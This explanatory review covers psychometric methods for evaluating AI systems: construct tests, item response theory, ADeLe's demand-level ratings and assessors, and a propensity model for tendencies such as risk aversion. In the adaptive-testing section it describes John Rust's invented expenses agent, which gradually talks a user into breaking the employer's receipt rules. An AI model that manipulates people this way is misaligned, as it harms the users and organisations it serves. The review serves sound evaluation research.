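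The authors say that such assessments are less vulnerable to data contamination because there are no standard answers to memorise. This is right, but a developer who knows the marking criteria can still train a model to sound warm. Live assessments also cost more, and raters may disagree, so the authors want evaluators to report how closely the raters agree. They would keep benchmarks but improve them with item response theory and with software that writes new questions of known difficulty.

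The paper's most practical proposal concerns supervision. At first, doctors would check everything the AI system produced. Later, if evaluators could predict success case by case, a clinic would reject output that was likely to be wrong, accept output that was clearly likely to be right, and ask a doctor only about borderline cases. This would save doctors a lot of time, but it needs very accurate predictions. If the clinic accepts 10,000 answers that each have a 99% chance of being right, about 100 will be wrong and unchecked by a doctor. The authors recognise that the decision should depend on what is at stake, but they report no trial of the scheme.

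### Using the tests during development

Wang and colleagues also want developers to use construct tests while building a system. Their pipeline, already in the December 2023 version of the preprint, is modelled on schooling. A school that wants pupils to solve problems teaches problem-solving, tests for it, and changes the teaching when results are poor. A developer would likewise choose the abilities and values a system needs, test candidate models for them, direct training at the weaknesses, and test again before release.

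One of their examples is a legal assistant. A model that weighs evidence well and examines competing arguments critically might be worth training on legal texts even if it knows little law. Identifying such a model early could avoid a lot of wasted training. But if developers train a model until its critical-thinking score rises, the score may stop predicting how the model handles a real case. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training and check the scores against results outside the test.

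### One person or 1,250

Psychometricians analyse 1,250 answers from one person differently from one answer each from 1,250 people, and it is unclear which case applies to an AI system. In the personality study, each prompted character counted as a separate respondent. Wang and colleagues ask whether prompts create different persons, whether a model is still the same person after further training, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population.

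They suggest using variance to decide whether to treat an AI system as one person or as a population. People differ a good deal from one another, while one person who takes a test repeatedly gets similar scores, with small changes from things like mood. So evaluators could treat a system as one person if its answers vary little across settings, and as a population if they vary a lot. The variances found in human studies could serve as a benchmark for what counts as little or a lot.

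The weakness is that researchers can make the variance almost as large as they like. In the personality study, GPT-4o's extraversion score moved across nearly the whole scale because researchers prompted the model to change it. One good actor could produce just as large a difference by filling in a questionnaire first as a recluse and then as a show-off. Large variance can also be noise, if a model's answers change erratically whenever someone rewords a question.

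Wang and colleagues' other suggestion, multilevel modelling, is more promising. It divides the variance in scores among prompts, personas and models. For example, if the variance between personas' average scores is 0.6 and the variance when one persona answers reworded prompts is 0.2, then 75% of the total lies between personas, so the characters are fairly stable. The personality study has this layered structure, so its 1,250 respondents are closer to 50 characters measured 25 times each. That is useful evidence about how well a model plays characters, but a comparison of the models themselves would have 18 cases.

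Sühr and colleagues list the same question among the field's open problems and add that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard had about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few original models.

### Comparing people and AI systems question by question

Some evaluators want to compare AI systems with people, so the same questions have to work for both. Wang and colleagues recommend checking this with methods for detecting differential item functioning. The evaluator matches people and AI systems of equal overall ability and compares how often each group gets a particular question right. If a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of −1 for people and 1 for AI systems, then at an ability of 0, people answer it correctly 82% of the time and AI systems 18%, which makes it unfair to the AI systems as a measure of the shared ability.

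Sühr and colleagues put the general requirement in a formula. For a question i, the answer X is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ (xi) is the person's true level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is a constant for that question and εᵢ is random error. If people and models with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers, the test has measurement invariance. If λ differs between the groups, a question about parties may say a lot about extraversion in people and very little about it in a model, and comparing their scores makes no sense.

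These checks require some questions that already work the same way for people and AI systems, because the evaluator uses those questions to match the two on ability. If most questions work differently for the two groups, the evaluator can't match them. Discarding every question that fails would also remove the tasks on which people and AI differ most. A hospital deciding how to divide work between them would want to know about those tasks.

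### Adaptive tests and conversations

Zhuang and colleagues are the most confident that methods developed for people will transfer. They note that running one model through the full HELM benchmark takes more than 4,000 GPU hours or costs about $10,000. In one study they cite, 50 questions chosen from nearly 1,000 were enough to rank systems almost as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In another, the original scores on six benchmarks could be reconstructed from as few as 3% of the questions.

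Item response theory can also find bad questions. One question in a reading-comprehension benchmark had negative discrimination, meaning that better models were less likely to get it right, because its labelled answer was wrong. These methods make evaluation cheaper and better, but a short test that reproduces a benchmark's ranking is only as valid as the benchmark.

Zhuang and colleagues also propose looking for contaminated models the way examiners look for candidates who have seen the exam in advance, by checking whether they get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. This proposal transfers less well, because an AI system's abilities may normally be that uneven. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a new discipline, "Machine Psychometrics".

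They also assume that the ability being tested stays the same during a short test, even if the answers fluctuate. John Rust, co-author of a psychometrics textbook that *Beyond Benchmarks* cites, thinks this is wrong for chatbots. In *When Intelligence Left the Test* (2026), he imagines two AI agents that both score 82 out of 100 on a benchmark and then answer questions about an employer's expenses policy. One asks what the expense was and insists on an itemised receipt. The other says that a dinner should be fine, then that an expensive one should be fine, then that the missing receipt can be explained. Each reply sounds plausible, but by the end the agent has talked the user into breaking the rules.

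The standard model in item response theory assumes that answers are independent for a given level of ability, so it fits a conversation badly when one reply affects the next. Rust's dialogues are invented, but Tosato and colleagues found that question order changes a model's answers, which is evidence of the same problem.

Rust still wants to build on item response theory and adaptive testing. An evaluator would decide beforehand how to choose each new question based on the conversation so far, when to stop, and how to count each reply as evidence. For the expenses agent, the evaluator would ask questions designed to make it overlook receipts and approvals. The evaluator would then estimate where the agent is dependable and where it fails, stating the uncertainty for each part. The test would be repeated as the model and its users changed.

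## 2025 to 2026: predicting success and failure from abilities and tendencies

In March 2025 a team that included Sun, Xie and Hernández-Orallo posted a preprint with a working test of the kind the position paper had called for. Nature published a revised version on 1 April 2026. The method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates how much a task requires each of 18 abilities and estimates how much of each ability an AI system has. A February 2026 paper that Sun also co-wrote adds tendencies such as avoiding risk.

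### The scales

Eleven of the scales are cognitive. They cover attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction and learning, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, and three kinds of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), such as knowing what one does not know. Five more cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences, and of everyday facts.

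The last two scales measure features that make a task harder or easier without changing the ability it needs. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have already appeared in books, tests or online, and is meant to catch data contamination. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need. If an exam marks ten easy sums as a single question, a system may fail because of one slip, though the arithmetic is no harder. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

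Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating this task 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Levels are meant to be comparable across scales. A task is at level 4 if at least 95% of random groups of 10,000 people would include somebody who can do it, but fewer than 95% of groups of 1,000 would, so fewer than about three people in 1,000 can do a level-4 task. But most children pass the Sally-Anne task by about the age of five, so the levels are better understood as ratings on a written scale than as facts about how many people would succeed.

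### Using a language model as the rater

The team took text-only questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks from olympiad mathematics to law-school admission tests. They gave GPT-4o one question and one rubric at a time. Each rubric describes the levels of a scale and gives three examples of each level. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before choosing a level. The 16,108 questions that passed the team's quality checks required 289,944 ratings.

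Five of the authors checked 900 of these ratings, 50 per scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed the large disagreements and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually treat 0.7 as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the humans before the discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the humans' final ratings. Two raters who are one level apart on a six-level scale get 0.83, so GPT-4o was typically within about a level of the humans.

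This is good enough for broad distinctions, though people who had not worked on the project might read the rubrics differently. Agreement is also easy when most questions clearly score 0, as they do for understanding other minds. Some errors were large. For example, the humans gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether their results depended on GPT-4o by repeating the ratings with other models. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.83, and the predictions of success were nearly the same. For a much smaller Llama model, agreement averaged 0.74 and the predictions were somewhat worse. These checks do not rule out errors that all language models share.

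### From success rates to an ability profile

To measure an AI system's ability on one scale, the team plots its success rate at each demand level. For example, a question counts at level 3 of logical reasoning only if none of its other demands is above 3, because otherwise a failure could easily have another cause. The team then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the points.

The ability is the area under this curve from level 0 upwards. The authors usually describe it as the level at which the system succeeds half the time, which is almost the same as the area when the curve starts near 100%. The two can differ a lot for weak systems. For example, a curve that starts at 62% and crosses 50% at level 1 has an area of 1.95.

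Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower this percentage to below 40%, but it would not change the model's success rate at each level or its ability. This is an advantage of measuring ability over using a benchmark score, which changes with the mix of easy and hard questions.

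ADeLe also differs from item response theory, which estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of many test takers. When the test takers are AI systems, they change every few months, and the estimates can change with them. ADeLe rates difficulty with the rubrics, so it can rate a question that nobody has answered, and it estimates a system's ability only from that system's own answers.

The scale's top level, 5+, is open-ended, which makes strong systems hard to measure. The data don't distinguish level 5 from level 8, and the best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly. To make the success curve fall, the team assumes that success is zero at level 20 and gives this assumed point half of the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on that assumption. Some abilities also have few usable level-5 questions, with only one for verbal expression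 and 13 for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues plan a second rubric that would divide 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, and newer models make this more urgent.

### Finding the weak ability

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison between system and task with four abilities. Suppose a system's levels are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second. The comparison also suggests raising that ability or finding a version of the task that needs less of it.

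Turning this into a probability is harder. One simple formula in the supplement applies a logistic function to each difference between ability and demand, then takes the geometric mean of the results. Here the four values are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and their geometric mean, leaving out the formula's term for guessing, is 52%. That is about an even chance of success on a task the system is expected to fail. The formula lets the three strengths make up for the weakness, even though skill at spelling, for example, does not help with algebra.

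In real tasks, the demands also tend to rise together. Two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8, and both involve abstraction and learning. If a model fails a question at level 4 on abstraction, logical reasoning and critical thinking, its curves for all three drop, and readers can't tell from the profile which demand caused the failure. For spatial reasoning, success did not even fall as demands rose, perhaps because the benchmarks have so few suitable questions.

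### What the benchmarks and models looked like

The ratings are useful even if no model is tested, because they show what a benchmark requires. The Civil Service Examination questions are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time have questions that are all of similar difficulty, so they cannot distinguish a good system from a very good one.

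The team then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The newest were OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge mostly increased with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model did only slightly better than the second-largest.

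The team told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but limited their answers to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the reasoning models had 16,384. This higher limit may explain some of the difference between the two groups' results. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

### Whether language models can reason

Researchers have confidently claimed both that language models can reason and that they cannot. In the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the two sides using tests with very different demands. For example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but scores 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues rated GSM8K at the low end of the reasoning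 scales, the easy olympiad problems mostly around level 3, and the hard ones mostly at level 4, which is near the limit of what this model can do.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums this up as "AI can reason – but only to a point". That is a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, because it treats reasoning as a matter of degree and explains why a good score on easy problems is a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

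Other cases are more debatable. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves discs between pegs. Success collapsed as they added discs, which they took as evidence that the models' reasoning is limited. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra discs mainly increase volume, while the reasoning demand stays at about levels 2 to 4. A critic could say that following a rule correctly for hundreds of steps is part of reasoning well. The ratings cannot settle this disagreement, because the rubrics already treat the length of a solution as separate from reasoning.

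### How well the predictions work

The team trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each of the 15 models. It uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The team compared it with one that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

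They measured AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance and the actual success rate, so 0.01 means one percentage point.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
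|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.747 (0.038) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 (0.001) | 0.704 (0.043) | 0.699 (0.090) |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 (0.006) | 0.701 (0.045) | 0.644 (0.089) |

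(Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. These are averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The second and third rows, and the 0.011 in the first, are preprint figures. The rest are from the Nature version.)

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranks questions as well as the ADeLe assessor does, but its probabilities are less accurate. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the ADeLe assessor took four seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to rate the questions. On new benchmarks, which matter most to people with a new use for a model, ADeLe is clearly better than both alternatives.

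The fourth row is a tougher comparison, in which the team asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. This gave 0.699 on new benchmarks, against 0.747 for ADeLe. The detailed ratings therefore improve the ranking of questions modestly, but their probabilities are much better calibrated. The three measures in the last row are not abilities, yet they also predict a good deal. Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence that benchmark makers often raise difficulty in ways that have little to do with what they want to test.

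The assessor learns from a model's past results which demands go with failure. It does not use the ability profile, so these results do not test the profile directly. When the team instead compared abilities with demands, the best version of the averaging formula had an AUROC of 0.757, and its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. The profile therefore contains useful information, but much of ADeLe's predictive success comes from the trained assessor.

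Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like a mistake, because in the preprint 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is a different measure from accuracy. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues think reasoning models are harder to predict because the collection has too few questions that are very difficult for them.

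All the questions also came from benchmarks, and the team chose ones that a program could mark, leaving out tasks that need long answers or have several good answers. That excludes most of what a doctor says to a patient. A clinic that wanted to accept some AI output without a doctor's check, as *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes, would need to train and test an assessor on its own cases.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

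A system may be able to do a task and still fail because of how it tends to behave. One of ADeLe's co-authors wrote in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that extending ADeLe to such tendencies, or propensities, could help with safety testing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) provides such an extension. Sun is 13th of the paper's 14 authors.

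They use the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A system that avoids all risk takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. More ability never hurts, and the two-parameter model of item response theory reflects this, because success in it only rises with θ. Risk aversion needs a model in which success peaks inside a band:

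P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, r is half its width, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The steepness is a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1. The first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the peak exactly 1, however narrow the band. Using a′ instead of a makes the sides of the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability of success at the limits near one half.

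For the gamble, the limits are −3 (reckless) and 1 (slightly too cautious). With a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. A system at θ = −1, the middle of the band, has a success probability of 1.00. The probability falls to about 0.54 at θ = 1 and about 0.04 for a very cautious system at θ = 3. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model, so one framework covers both abilities and tendencies.

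The width of the band depends on the task. For example, a system biased toward red might have to choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias would do so when the blue pot holds $200.

### Testing the propensity model

The team studied four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each. Two of the three options suit systems at opposite ends of the tendency, and the third is a poor choice for any system. GPT-4.1 rated the limits of each question's band from −3 to 3. The team then looked for the value of θ that best explained each model's right and wrong answers.

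They tested 12 models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten from six open families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and versions of DeepSeek-R1). They prompted each model to show a tendency at one of seven strengths, and also tested it without such a prompt. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested and measured values was at least 0.9.

Extraversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching a correlation of 0.9. GPT-4o's was 0.60, although its questionnaire score for extraversion had moved across almost the whole scale in the personality study. The two results do not contradict each other, because the prompts and measures differ. A model may give a recluse's answers on a questionnaire and still choose the sociable option when that is plainly the right answer.

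The unprompted results are better evidence of how a model normally behaves. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end, and GPT-4o scored −1.34. A model that misjudges the odds could also look reckless, so the team tried to limit this problem by keeping the questions easy.

They next tested whether tendencies improve predictions on other tasks. They used 360 questions about short texts. Half of the questions could not be answered from the text, so a system that always gives an answer would often be wrong. An assessor with only the 18 ADeLe ratings had an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on how the team prompted the models. Adding a rating for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by about 0.02.

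On six ordinary benchmarks from the ADeLe collection, adding ratings for three of the tendencies made almost no difference when the assessor had been trained on questions from the same benchmark (a gain of 0.0015). When it had not, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0068), but it is small. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave the assessor ratings of the questions, without the tendencies they had measured in each model. The experiment therefore shows that the new ratings help with prediction, but not that a model's score for recklessness on one test predicts how recklessly it behaves on another.

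As in the personality study, most of the tendencies came from prompts rather than training, and the three-option questions make each tendency unusually easy to see. The authors expect tendencies to matter more when an AI system works alone for a long time or deals with people, and they leave those settings to future work.
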